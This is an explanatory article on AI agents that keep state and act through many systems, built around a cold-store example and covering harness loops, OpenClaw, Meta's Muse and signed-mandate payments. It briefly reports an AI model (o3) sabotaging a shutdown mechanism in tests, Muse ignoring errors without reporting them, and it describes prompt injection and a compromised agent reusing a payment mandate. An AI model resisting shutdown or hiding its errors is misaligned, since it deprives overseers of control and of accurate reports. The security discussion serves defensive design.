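# AI agents that act through many separate systems from one continuing process

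## What counts as one AI process acting through many surfaces?

An AI agent is a software system in which a trained model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out, with people directing few or none of the individual steps. Some agents work inside a single program, such as a code editor. Others run for days, keep notes on their work and act through very different systems, such as a mailbox, a bank account, a delivery fleet and a building's controls.

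Software that acts for a user is much older than the language models behind today's agents. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 1950, when Claude Shannon built a metal mouse that found its way through an unfamiliar maze by trial and error. In 1997 Franklin and Graesser listed persistence among the features that distinguish an agent from an ordinary program. Around the same time the research institute SRI International proposed its Open Agent Architecture, in which a central server held a list of tasks and separate programs took the ones they could do. Language models broadened what such software can do, because one model can turn a plain-language instruction into steps on many systems.

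Suppose a food wholesaler runs such an agent at a cold store. At two in the morning the agent receives an alarm message that a freezer has warmed to −9 °C. It queries the building controller and finds that the freezer's compressor has stopped. It opens a repair firm's website in a browser, books the first visit of the day and pays the call-out fee from the wholesaler's account. A van full of frozen fish is due at five, so the agent uses the dispatch software to redirect it to another cold store across town. Then it records what it has done and schedules a temperature check for eight o'clock. A present-day agent might not complete all these steps without a mistake.

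### The parts of the system

A surface is an external system through which the agent can read or act. The cold store has five: the alarm mailbox, the building controller, the repair firm's website, the payment account and the dispatch software. An actuator is a device, such as a motor, valve or lock, that turns a command into a physical effect. The compressor's motor is an actuator, and in the story the agent only reads the controller's record of it, though with the right permission the agent could also send a command to restart the motor.

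The van is different, because a driver reads the new address and steers. Toner and colleagues give similar examples. A program that manages a shop's stock may have access only to the internet, yet it can affect the physical world without robotic parts by hiring people through online platforms or ordering goods to an address.

An agent's model is the trained network that chooses the next step. The harness is the ordinary software that calls the model, runs its commands and stores its state. A tool call is a structured request from the model, such as an order to pay an invoice, which the harness carries out on the relevant surface.

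Persistent state means the goals, notes, task lists and schedules that survive the end of a conversation or a restart. At the cold store, it includes the goal of keeping the stock frozen, the note about the repair visit and the check scheduled for eight. The agent process is the running system made up of the model, the harness, the persistent state and the credentials (the keys and tokens that give access to the surfaces).

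NIST, the US government's standards institute, similarly describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" (another word for the harness) that equips the model with tools, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). This definition covers more than the agent process described here because it doesn't require lasting memory or more than one surface.

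Four more terms come from computer security and industry. Prompt injection is text placed in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, such as a line hidden in the repair firm's web page. Least privilege means giving a program only the access its present task needs, such as a payment key that works only for repair bills. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the building controller. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and sets actuators in a fast, fixed cycle.

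### Four tests

The field has no agreed definition of "AI agent". Instead of setting a cutoff, Toner and colleagues describe four properties that a system can have to different degrees: complexity of goals, complexity of environment, independent planning, and direct action. Whether a system is one process with many surfaces is closer to a yes-or-no question than how agentic it is, and four tests settle most cases.

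1. Shared goals and state: everything the system does serves the same stored goals, and every part of the work reads and updates the same records. The agent can take the repair booking into account when it decides about the van.
2. Unlike surfaces: the system works through at least two surfaces that differ in what they control and in the permission they demand. Two mailboxes are alike. A mailbox and a bank account are not.
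3. Outside effects: the system changes something beyond its own computer, and the change lasts. NIST limits its inquiry in nearly the same way, to agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself".
4. Unprompted running: the system goes from step to step, and responds to alarms and schedules, without a person prompting each step. A manager who must approve large payments does not spoil this, because the agent still produces the steps and the manager only permits them.

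| System | Shared goals and state | Unlike surfaces | Outside effects | Unprompted running | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezer agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |
| Plain chatbot | Within a conversation | No | No | No | Fails |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Team of separate agents | No, unless they share records | Yes, jointly | Yes | Yes | Fails, or doubtful if records are common |
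| Many copies of one model | No | Varies | Varies | Varies | Fails |

A plain chatbot answers when someone types, and its words change nothing until the reader acts on them. NIST leaves chatbots out of its inquiry unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have moved from chatbots that keep nothing between exchanges to systems with lasting workspaces, which hold files, browsers, calendars and permissions. A product labeled a chatbot may well count as one process acting through many surfaces if it has such a workspace and runs on a schedule.

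A thermostat doesn't qualify because it lacks a second, different kind of surface to act through, although it has a goal of sorts (the set temperature), runs all night without help and switches a real boiler. Broad definitions of an agent still include it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which, read literally, covers a thermostat because it defines an AI agent as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals.

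Whether a self-driving car qualifies depends on how one counts surfaces. Its steering, brakes and motor are separate actuators, but they belong to one machine and serve one activity, so on a strict count the car has a single surface. It would clearly qualify if the process that drives it also accepted bookings, charged passengers and ordered the car's repairs, but not if separate programs did those jobs and only sent the car an address.

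### One process on many machines

In ordinary computing, a process is one program running on one computer, and it ends when the computer crashes. An agent process can outlast any one program or machine because its continuity depends on its records and its authority to act.

The model supplies none of that continuity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its documentation that its interface is stateless by default, so each request has to carry the full history of the conversation. At the eight o'clock check, the freezer agent's model retains nothing of the alarm at two, so the harness has to supply the record again. Arbel and colleagues point out that the computation for a single conversation can also move among many chips in data centres on several continents.

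Engineers can also replace the harness without ending the agent process. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service that originally kept the harness, the working files and the event log in one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. When a container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, so a new harness can start after a crash, fetch the log by its session number and resume from the last recorded event.

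Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, turn this separation into a definition. They write a running agent at time $t$ as

$$\mathcal{A}_t = \mathcal{P}_t \triangleright (\mathcal{E}_t, \mathcal{S}_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the part that must persist, which consists of the agent's identity record, its private memory (including unfinished work) and its own versioned code. $\mathcal{E}_t$ is the replaceable machinery, which consists of the model, the harness and the host computer. $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of surfaces connected at time $t$, and the triangle means that the machinery runs the persistent part. When only the machinery changes, the identity record and the code version stay the same. Memory may grow, but it must continue the old record. In the freezer case, the agent process is everything in the formula except the surfaces.

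Zhao and Zhao tested this on their own working agent. They moved it from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced OpenAI's Codex harness and model with Anthropic's Claude Code and a Claude model, then switched its chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Its identity and memory records, code version and 22 old task numbers were preserved. In another trial, a two-stage task paused on a laptop after its first stage and finished correctly on a desktop. The controlled trials involved only simple sorting and arithmetic, and a person supervised the longest series of them. This is decent evidence that an agent's records can survive such changes, but hardly any evidence about how the agent will behave afterward, because a new model may make different choices from the same notes.

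Tests for such agents rely on the same separation. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark in which each run opens 32 fresh conversations, linked only by the agent's stored private state. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers holds a related view about chat, that the user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. An agent process can extend such a thread across many conversations and surfaces.

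### Teams and copies

The freezer job could instead be split among five separate agents, one for each surface, each with its own memory, goals and keys. They would not be one process, even if they passed messages and the wholesaler got the same repair, because the payments agent would have only the information the others sent it and no agent would have more than one surface.

When agents share records, it is harder to tell whether they are one process. *Agent Security RFI*, which compares the security of chatbots and agents, says that networked agents may write to shared memory and that a network may span several operators. For NIST, a single agent system can contain several sub-agents and software that orchestrates them. If one coordinator holds the goals, keeps the only task list and issues the access keys, the sub-agents are workers inside one process. Agents from five companies are not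 one process just because they share a notice board. Many arrangements will fall between these two cases, and a practical sign of a single process is that a new goal or a revoked key takes effect for every member at once.

Arbel and colleagues, who are legal scholars and a philosopher, propose treating entities as one agent when they act together to bring about a coherent set of goals. They imagine a household in 2030 whose assistant launches seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, consults another company's model and works alongside a cluster of small open-source agents. A government network ends up breached, and nobody can say how many actors took part.

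The argument for this uses the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's acts will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content whenever either of them gets her way, punishing only one deters neither, so the law has to treat them as a unit.

That seems right for a law that aims to deter. But goals are hard to observe, and Arbel and colleagues concede that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals. An operator can inspect task lists and credentials, so the test of shared goals and state uses stored goals and excludes any aims a model may have picked up in training.

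Many copies of one model fail that test. Thousands of firms may run the same model at once, but the copies share only their weights, the numbers set during training. The cold store's agent, for example, has no access to a bakery's orders.

Under the test of shared state, simultaneous runs with separate memories and plans are different agents. This holds even if identical weights give them the same inclinations, so that they could work toward the same end without a common record. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted, resistance increased when the prompt stated that the computer held the model's only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. Sensitivity to dramatic wording would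 explain the result equally well, and the copies have no common task list under either explanation. Philosophers have not settled the wider question of AI identity. One typical question in that debate, according to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), is whether separate memories and plans make simultaneous runs different agents.

The question is harder when someone copies the stored state along with the model. Suppose a technician restores the freezer agent's midnight backup on a second server while the original is still running. Both copies have the same goals, memories and payment key. Both receive the alarm at two, and each books and pays for a repair. They have a common past, but neither sees the other's new notes, so they are now separate processes, though they share the same powers.

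Zhao and Zhao write that "copying memory does not copy authority". In their design, only one continuation of an agent may act at a time. Each handover raises a counter, and software that checks the counter refuses any instance with an old value. A stray copy with a working key can keep acting through services that don't check the counter, which may include Slack and Telegram, until someone revokes the key or the service blocks the copy.

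## How can one process operate many interfaces?

One model can operate a mailbox, a building controller and a van-dispatch program because in each case it takes in text and images and produces text. The harness translates some of that text into commands in the format each surface requires, then translates the surface's response back into text or an image. To add a surface, a developer usually writes or installs some translation code without changing the model.

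The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, divides an agent system into models, guardrails and architecture choices, harnesses, and tools. The harness runs the same loop for every interface, with different tools for each.

### One turn of the loop

An agent process spends most of its time waiting. Something has to wake it, such as an incoming message, an alarm or a timer. The harness then calls the model again and again until the model has nothing more to do for the moment. In simplified form:

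```
loop forever:
    event = wait_for(message, alarm or timer)
    task  = find_or_create_task(event)

    repeat:
        context  = instructions + task + relevant_memory + recent_results
        proposal = model(context, available_tools)

        if proposal is "finished" or "wait":
            save(task, next_wake_up)
            break

        if needs_approval(proposal):
            save(task, "waiting for a person", proposal)
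            break

        if forbidden(proposal):
            result = "refused" + reason
        else:
            save(task, "about to do", proposal)
            result = run(proposal, stored_credential)

        save(task, "result", result)
```

When the cold store's alarm goes off at two in the morning, the harness finds no open task about the freezer, so it creates one. It then assembles the context, which is everything the model will read on this call: the standing instructions, the task, any relevant notes and a list of available tools. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything the harness leaves out of the context cannot affect the decision.

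The model responds with a proposed tool call, such as a request to read the freezer's temperature and compressor status. Nothing has happened outside the computer yet. The harness checks that the tool exists, that the request has the right form and that the rules allow it. If so, the harness attaches the credential, sends the command and receives the reading. A refusal also goes back to the model as a result, so the model can propose something else. When an action needs a person's approval, the turn ends, and the person's answer is later the event that starts a new turn.

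The harness saves the task before and after each action. If it crashes just after sending the repair booking, it restarts and finds a note that it was about to book, but no result. The agent should then check for an existing booking before making another. Some programming interfaces accept a unique number with each request so that repeating the request with the same number has no further effect, but web pages often lack this protection.

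This loop also lets an agent use several surfaces at once. While the repair firm prepares a confirmation, the harness can handle an event about the van. The model may make its decisions one at a time, but the jobs overlap because most of the time is spent waiting for something outside the agent.

### Three kinds of connection

**Programming interfaces.** A programming interface, or API, accepts commands in a fixed format and returns named values. The building controller might return a temperature of −9.0 and a compressor status of "stopped", which leaves the model little to misread. Errors are usually explicit too. On the web, code 403 means that the service refuses the request, often because the key lacks permission, and code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests. The harness can react to these codes without calling the model. But an API gives no warning when a well-formed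 command has the wrong content, so the dispatch software will report success even if the agent redirects the wrong van.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, reduces the work of connecting such interfaces. Without a standard, ten harnesses and twenty surfaces could require 200 connectors. Under MCP, each surface has a small program called a server and each harness has a matching client, for a total of thirty components. The server publishes a list of tools, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it requires. The harness gives this list to the model and passes the model's requests to the server.

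APIs are also the easiest connection to restrict, because a service can issue a key that works only for certain commands. Meta's announcement of its personal agent, *Introducing Muse* (2026), gives the example of a user who lets Muse read email but not send it. Permissions for Muse can also cover a single task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). MCP doesn't restrict access by itself. If a server holds an unrestricted key, the agent can do anything the server's tools can do with that key.

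**Computer use.** Many businesses, perhaps including the repair firm, have a website for people but no API. With computer use, the harness takes a screenshot, the model outputs a place to click or text to type, and the harness carries out the action and takes another screenshot. Some browser tools also give the model the page's text and layout. The agent can then use almost any software that a person can, but it needs many more steps. A booking that takes one API call may require a dozen clicks, each followed by a new screenshot.

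Web designers choose how errors appear, so an error may show up as a red message, a grey button or a page that looks unchanged. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* relays a Reuters report that, in Meta's internal tests of Muse, an agent watching for hard-to-find tickets stopped refreshing the page. To the model, an old page can look identical to a current page with no new tickets. The agent also sometimes ignored errors without reporting them.

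Sites may also block an agent. HotNews.ro, a Romanian news site, describes a test by a journalist at The Verge in which a shop's security system blocked Muse soon after the agent had reached the same shop. Axios reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete accounts that use automated agents.

Computer use is harder to narrow because a login typically carries all the account owner's powers. The wholesaler can give the agent its own account with fewer rights, if the site offers one. The harness can restrict the browser to listed sites, or stop the agent before it clicks a final order button. But that stop depends on recognizing the button, which may fail if the site's owner redesigns the page.

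**Messages to people and other agents.** The model reads ordinary language from people such as a driver or a supplier's clerk, or from another company's agent. A reply can arrive in a minute, next week or never, so the harness has to treat it as a new event and reload the task when it comes. Typical errors are silence, vagueness and misunderstanding. A driver who replies "ok" may have read only half the address, and another agent can confirm a task it hasn't done. A cautious design therefore checks another interface for evidence, such as the van's position.

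An operator can limit whom the agent may contact, or have it write drafts for a person to send. These limits are a poor guide to what the messages can achieve, because people such as the van's driver act on the messages.

### How the process persists

Harnesses usually build persistence from four fairly ordinary kinds of storage.

Memory files hold facts, preferences and records of past work, either as plain text documents or as database entries. A model can take in only a limited amount of text on each call, so a long-running agent can't load everything. The harness searches the files and inserts the passages that seem relevant. If the search misses the note that the second cold store is closed on Sundays, the agent will act as though it had never recorded the fact.

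A task queue records each unfinished task's goal, which steps are complete, what the agent is waiting for and which worker has taken the task. Memory could hold this information in prose, but a queue lets ordinary code find every overdue task without calling the model.

Scheduled wake-ups make the agent act when nobody writes to it. The harness saves them on disk so that a restart doesn't erase them. They can run only while the computer is awake, so if the wholesaler runs the harness on a laptop and someone shuts the lid, the eight o'clock check will not happen at eight. The harness must then either run the missed task late or skip it. Running late is clearly better for a freezer check, but not for a reminder about a meeting that has ended.

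Stored credentials let the agent return to its interfaces without asking the owner to log in again. Developers often store them apart from the memory files, because the text in memory goes to the model. Anthropic's documentation describes a proxy, a relay program between the agent and outside services, that adds the credential to each request. The agent can then pay an invoice without the payment key entering the model's context, so the model can't leak the key into a message or a log. Unless the proxy has further rules, it will also add the key to a request for a foolish payment. The documentation also recommends limiting the agent's other resources, for example by giving it only the folders it needs, preferably read-only, and restricting its network access to specific addresses.

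The four kinds of storage can fail separately. If someone revokes the payment key, the agent still has its goals and schedule, so it may keep trying to pay. If someone deletes the queue but leaves the keys, the agent keeps its access but has no record of why it was using it.

### Parallel sub-agents

A coordinator can divide a job among several sub-agents, each with a fresh context and a smaller set of tools. For the freezer, one sub-agent could compare repair firms while another looks for space in other cold stores. Neither needs the payment key. The coordinator collects their results and updates the shared task list. Because each sub-agent reads only the material for its own part, the job can use more text than would fit in one model call.

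The sub-agents get the goal only from what the coordinator writes down. If the coordinator doesn't tell the second sub-agent that the cargo is fish, that sub-agent may return a store that accepts only packaged ice cream.

Parallel work also creates collisions. Meta's developer site shows how to prevent them in programming by starting each sub-agent in an isolated worktree, a separate working copy of the same code. A programmer or an agent can merge the copies afterward and discard a bad one. Most other surfaces can't be copied this way. There is one van and one bank account, and if two sub-agents each book a repair, there will be two visits. For these surfaces, the queue needs a lock, which reserves an action for one worker until it finishes or a time limit passes. The simplest arrangement is to let sub-agents read in parallel and have only the coordinator make outside changes.

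### The freezer case, step by step

The following log adds invented details to the example of the night at the cold store. It lists looking at the repair firm's website separately from taking action there, because only taking action commits the wholesaler to anything.

| Time | What the agent does | Surface | Credential | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Reads the alarm message | Alarm mailbox | Read-only mail token | New task: freezer at −9 °C; message number |
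| 02:01 | Asks for temperature and compressor status | Building controller | Read-only controller key | Compressor stopped; time of reading |
| 02:03 | Looks up free appointments | Repair firm's website, by computer use | Wholesaler's saved login | Earliest visit 07:00; call-out fee €120 |
| 02:05 | Books the visit | Repair firm's website, by computer use | Same login | "About to book", then the booking number |
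| 02:07 | Pays the call-out fee | Payment account | Key that works only for repair bills | "About to pay", then the receipt number |
| 02:09 | Changes the van's destination | Dispatch software | Token that can change addresses | Old and new address; driver not yet confirmed |
| 02:20 | Wakes on a timer and looks for the driver's reply | Dispatch software | Same token | Driver confirmed at 02:16 |
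| 02:21 | Schedules a check and ends the turn | None; the harness's own scheduler | None | Wake-up at 08:00 with task number |

The third step shows the advantage of shared records. The repairer can't come before seven and the fish is due at five, so the agent has a reason to send the van elsewhere.

The agent runs as one process, but its credentials remain separate. The controller key doesn't let it restart the compressor, and the payment key doesn't let it buy a new freezer. The website login is the least restrictive of the five because it lets the agent do anything the wholesaler's account can do on that site, including cancelling other appointments.

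At eight, the timer starts the harness, which loads the task and gets a new temperature reading from the controller. If the temperature is falling, the agent can close the task. If it isn't, the agent can use the booking number to ask the repair firm whether anyone came. But the record may be wrong. The model could have misread the calendar and saved a valid booking number for the following week. Every later model call would then start from the mistaken assumption that a repairer was coming at seven. The error would remain until the agent checked the website or the repairer called.

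### OpenClaw: an agent on the owner's computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that its owner runs on a personal computer or server and talks to through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By March 2026, about 247,000 users of GitHub, the code-sharing site, had starred the project. OpenClaw supplies the harness, and the owner connects it to a model from another company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

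The system centers on a program called the Gateway. ClawDocs' *Architecture Overview*, an unofficial guide, describes it as a single long-running process that links four other parts. The "Brain" assembles the prompt and calls the model. The "Hands" run commands, work with files, operate a browser and contact web services. A memory system keeps the records, and a "Heartbeat" wakes the agent at regular intervals. The owner can restart the Gateway without losing the files.

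Suppose the wholesaler sends the agent a WhatsApp message. The Gateway, which handles all the messaging accounts, receives it and checks that the data has the expected format. It then starts a turn, in which the Brain combines the message with stored material and the model proposes actions for the Hands. The answer goes back through WhatsApp. According to Agentway, another third-party guide, each computer runs only one Gateway, and only that Gateway opens a WhatsApp session. By default, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own computer.

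OpenClaw gets instructions for particular jobs from "skills", which are folders that each contain a text file of instructions. A skill for the cold store might explain how to query the controller and what temperature counts as an emergency. If two skills conflict, one in the current workspace takes precedence over one that came with the software. Adding a skill changes the text the model reads but not its weights.

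The memory consists of files in Markdown, a simple text format, which the owner can edit by hand. ClawDocs' *Core concepts* warns that storing these files locally doesn't keep them private from the model's provider. The harness inserts memory text into prompts, and by default it also sends pieces of memory to OpenAI to produce embeddings, lists of numbers that let a program search by meaning. The owner can use a local program to produce the embeddings instead, but keeping the prompts local too would require a local model.

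The heartbeat starts a turn every thirty minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. The model reads a short checklist and looks for anything that needs attention. If it finds nothing, it returns a set phrase and the owner is not notified. The thirty-minute setting produces 48 turns a day even if nothing happens, unless the owner restricts the active hours.

The Agent Stack's newsletter article *OpenClaw Architecture* explains that an outside service can trigger a turn through a webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. The owner chooses whether the webhook starts a turn immediately, as a freezer alarm should, or waits for the next heartbeat, which could be half an hour away. OpenClaw also has a scheduler for one-time jobs, fixed intervals and calendar patterns. It saves these jobs in a file and can run each one in the main conversation or in a fresh session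 without the earlier messages. Unless the owner asks for exact timing, the software spreads out recurring jobs set for the top of the hour, so they may start up to five minutes late.

The Agent Stack uses these parts to explain a phone call that an assistant makes to its owner at three in the morning. Time creates an event, the Gateway puts it in a queue, the agent runs a turn and a tool makes the call. The article adds "No emergence required", meaning that the call can be explained without supposing that the system developed a will of its own. This account correctly explains what starts the turn, but not why the model decided to call, which depends on the model, the checklist and the notes it read.

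These guides describe OpenClaw before version 2.0, which appeared on 30 August 2026 with a new interface and shared cloud sessions, so some defaults may have changed.

### Muse: a cloud computer for each user

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users write to it in its own app, on the web or through WhatsApp. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a software-made computer that shares physical hardware with others but operates separately. Meta says the machine contains the agent, a browser, the user's data and the credentials for connected services. Because the machine is in Meta's cloud, the agent keeps working after the user closes the app or switches off the phone.

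SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) lists email, calendars, financial services, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among Muse's connections. For the rest of the web, Muse uses a browser that the user can watch. Meta gives the example of asking Muse to sell a car. The agent would have to write an advertisement, fill in a site's forms, wait for offers, negotiate and report the results to the owner, possibly over several weeks. Meta's announcement includes no figures on how often Muse succeeds at this.

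The virtual machine keeps real credentials separate from the agent. SiliconANGLE quotes Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, as writing that the harness "runs in its own isolated cell" and doesn't receive real credentials. According to *What is Meta Muse?* (2026) by eesel, a company that sells agents to businesses, the agent, its workspace and its tools run inside a restricted Linux environment, while the real credentials stay in another compartment of the same machine. The agent handles surrogate tokens, which stand in for the passwords and keys. Muse can therefore use a password to log in to an airline, for example, without the password entering the model's context. This also applies to passwords that the user types into the browser.

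Every outgoing action also passes through Sentinel, a separate monitoring agent that allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it pays with a one-time card number. According to eesel, when Muse needs approval, execution stops and the question appears in the app outside the chat. In terms of the loop, Muse saves the proposed action and waits for another event. Users can inspect a record of what Muse has done and plans to do.

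Muse stores details from earlier conversations and uses them later without being asked. In Meta's example, it recalls dinner guests' dietary restrictions before sending invitations. Users can tell it to forget particular things. eesel also quotes a Hacker News commenter who could open Muse's system files, including its harness instructions, through the normal interface. This gives some outside support to Meta's description of the design, but it doesn't prove that the inner boundary holds.

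The separate machine protects users from one another more than from Meta. Data leaves the machine for model inference, the computation that produces each answer, so the model evidently runs elsewhere. Meta's rules forbid its staff from looking inside the machines, but according to SiliconANGLE, a Meta executive told Wired that they technically could. The company plans a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds.

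OpenClaw and Muse solve the same problem but differ in who runs and controls the agent. An OpenClaw owner holds the memory files and can change the harness, but must keep a computer running and decide what the agent may access. A Muse user gets continuous operation and ready-made limits, but depends on Meta for both. Both systems send the model's provider at least the text that the harness selects for each call, unless an OpenClaw owner uses a local model.

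### Current products

Several large companies released similar agents in 2026. The table's Muse row is based on Meta's announcement and press coverage of it. The rows for Google's Gemini Spark, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet are based on a HotNews.ro article that describes their functions but not when they ask for permission. These three rows are less certain than the first two.

| Product | Surfaces reached | Background operation | Approvals |
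|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Files, commands, browser, web services, messaging apps | Yes: heartbeat, scheduled jobs and outside triggers | Depend on the owner's settings |
| Muse (Meta) | Email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps; browser; purchases | Yes, after the user closes the app | Before sensitive actions such as emails and purchases |
| Gemini Spark (Google) | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs | Yes, several tasks at once | Not reported |
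| Dots (OpenAI) | Information sources and project documents; individual apps not reported | Yes, while the user does other work | User reviews the finished work; approval of single actions not reported |
| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | Work apps, including email and calendar; financial data for reports | Yes, with periodic checks and a morning summary | Not reported |

All five run in the background, but some meet the tests for one process acting through many surfaces more fully than others. Muse meets them because it can send mail and buy things under different permissions while working from one memory. OpenClaw meets them once its owner connects it to suitable surfaces. Gemini Spark can change a schedule and update a document, but the apps that HotNews.ro names all belong to Google, and one account may open all of them. The described uses of Dots and Claude Duet are mostly research, summaries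 and reports. An agent that prepares a report overnight persists, but it changes little outside its own files until it or a person acts on the report.

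## How does an agent spend and move money?

In the cold-store example, the agent paid a €120 call-out fee with a key that worked only for repair bills. Most large US banks don't offer outside agents a key like that. An agent that handles money today usually logs in with the customer's password, reads the account through a data-sharing service, pays with a restricted card or a signed authorization, or spends from a cryptocurrency wallet. These routes differ in who can tell that software is acting, how much an error can cost and whether anyone can get the money back.

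### Logging in with the customer's password

The customer gives the agent a username and password, or lets it use a password manager. The agent opens the bank's website in a browser and fills in the login form. If the bank sends a one-time code, the customer passes it to the agent. From then on the agent can click anything the customer could click, including the button that adds a new payee.

A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials, according to Gulf News. A legal update in the National Law Review therefore seems slightly too strong in saying that a bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer. The update adds that the agent has the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. Banks have more trouble working out whose agent it is than detecting it. Mother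 Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites a senior bank official who told Axios that banks find it hard to tell agents apart, or to tell an agent the customer authorized from one that has gone rogue. A bank may be able to recognize automated clicking, but it can't tell from the clicks what the customer asked for.

The customer can lose at most the balance plus any overdraft or credit line the login can reach, though the bank's transfer limits may slow the loss. Recovery depends on the type of payment. A customer can dispute a card purchase, but a wire transfer is usually final once the money has arrived. Chase has warned customers that authorized transactions might not be reversible, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

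### Read-only access through open banking

Open banking lets a customer share account data with an outside service. Muse gets this data through Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. The user picks a bank and either signs in on the bank's own site or gives Plaid the login details. If the user signs in at the bank, the bank can issue a token that permits reading the account data, and neither Plaid nor the agent needs the password. Plaid then fetches the data and passes it to Muse.

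According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits*, the shared data can include balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. Plaid's announcement doesn't describe Muse moving money between banks. So an agent could warn the wholesaler that Friday's wages will overdraw the account, but the wholesaler would have to make the transfer.

The bank can see that a data service is connected, but it may not see that an agent will read the results. The connection itself can't lose money because it has no payment command, so there is no payment to reverse. The customer can revoke the token, but this doesn't retrieve data the agent has already read.

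### Muse's single-use cards

Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payments company Stripe. To open an account, a user must prove their identity with a Social Security number or driver's license, according to Samler's *What to know about Link*. The user then connects the account to Muse. When Muse has filled a basket, it asks the user to approve the amount.

At the more than a million businesses that accept Link directly, the wallet can charge the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Stripe issues a virtual card number that works once and only for the approved purchase, according to Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026). Muse doesn't receive the original card details in either case. Link's page lists budgets that would remove the need to approve each purchase as a future feature.

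Stripe knows that an agent is buying, but the shop may not. *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (Rijo, 2026) reports that merchants that block automated visitors can't tell Meta's agent, Muse, apart from an ordinary bot. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reports that Shopify agreed in September to let Muse use its Shop Pay checkout, while Amazon blocked the agent from its retail site.

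The approved amount caps the loss, and the user can dispute the charge as with other card payments. The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout* also describes extra protection for lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. The return guarantee may help if Muse orders the wrong size, but it would be less useful if Muse books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong date.

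### A purchase with signed mandates

A card limit caps how much an agent can spend but leaves no proof of what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds that proof through mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the text has changed since.

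The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. The user therefore gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model. Ordinary code must also perform every check.

Suppose the cold store's manager wants the agent to buy a replacement door seal for up to €90 when it comes back into stock, even if she is asleep.

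1. **The user signs the limits.** The agent repeats back what it thinks it should buy, and the manager confirms this on the trusted surface, for instance with a fingerprint. She signs two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate names the seal and the acceptable shops, and the payment mandate sets the €90 limit and the card. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
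2. **The merchant signs the offer.** The seal comes back into stock at €84. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed record of the item and price.
3. **The agent signs this particular purchase.** It creates two "closed" mandates with its own key. Each is tied to the shop's record by a hash, a short code computed from the record that would change if anyone altered the price.
4. **The payment side checks the authority to pay.** The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which supplies the card credential, and to the card network if the network takes part. They check the signatures, confirm that the manager authorized this agent's key and test whether €84 on this card meets her conditions. If everything matches, the provider releases a credential for this payment.
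5. **The merchant checks the order.** The shop compares the hash with its own record and checks the seal against the manager's conditions. Its payment processor then confirms that the credential belongs to this checkout.
6. **The card's issuer decides.** The bank that issued the card can still decline the payment or ask the manager to confirm it in her banking app. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the payment message may include a signal that an agent is involved, so the network and the bank can see this too.

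The shop and the payment side then return signed receipts. If the manager is present, she sees the finished basket and signs the closed mandates herself, so the agent doesn't have to.

The network checks whether the agent may make the payment, and the hash lets it do so without the full list of goods. This check can't show whether the seal fits the freezer. The shop can compare the part number with the one in the mandate, but if the manager approved the wrong number, every signature will still be valid.

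An agent could try to use one open mandate for two purchases, turning a €90 limit into €180. The specification allows the agent to present the mandate again only after receiving a rejection. A compromised agent could ignore that rule, so the limit is more reliable if the credential provider also tracks used mandates.

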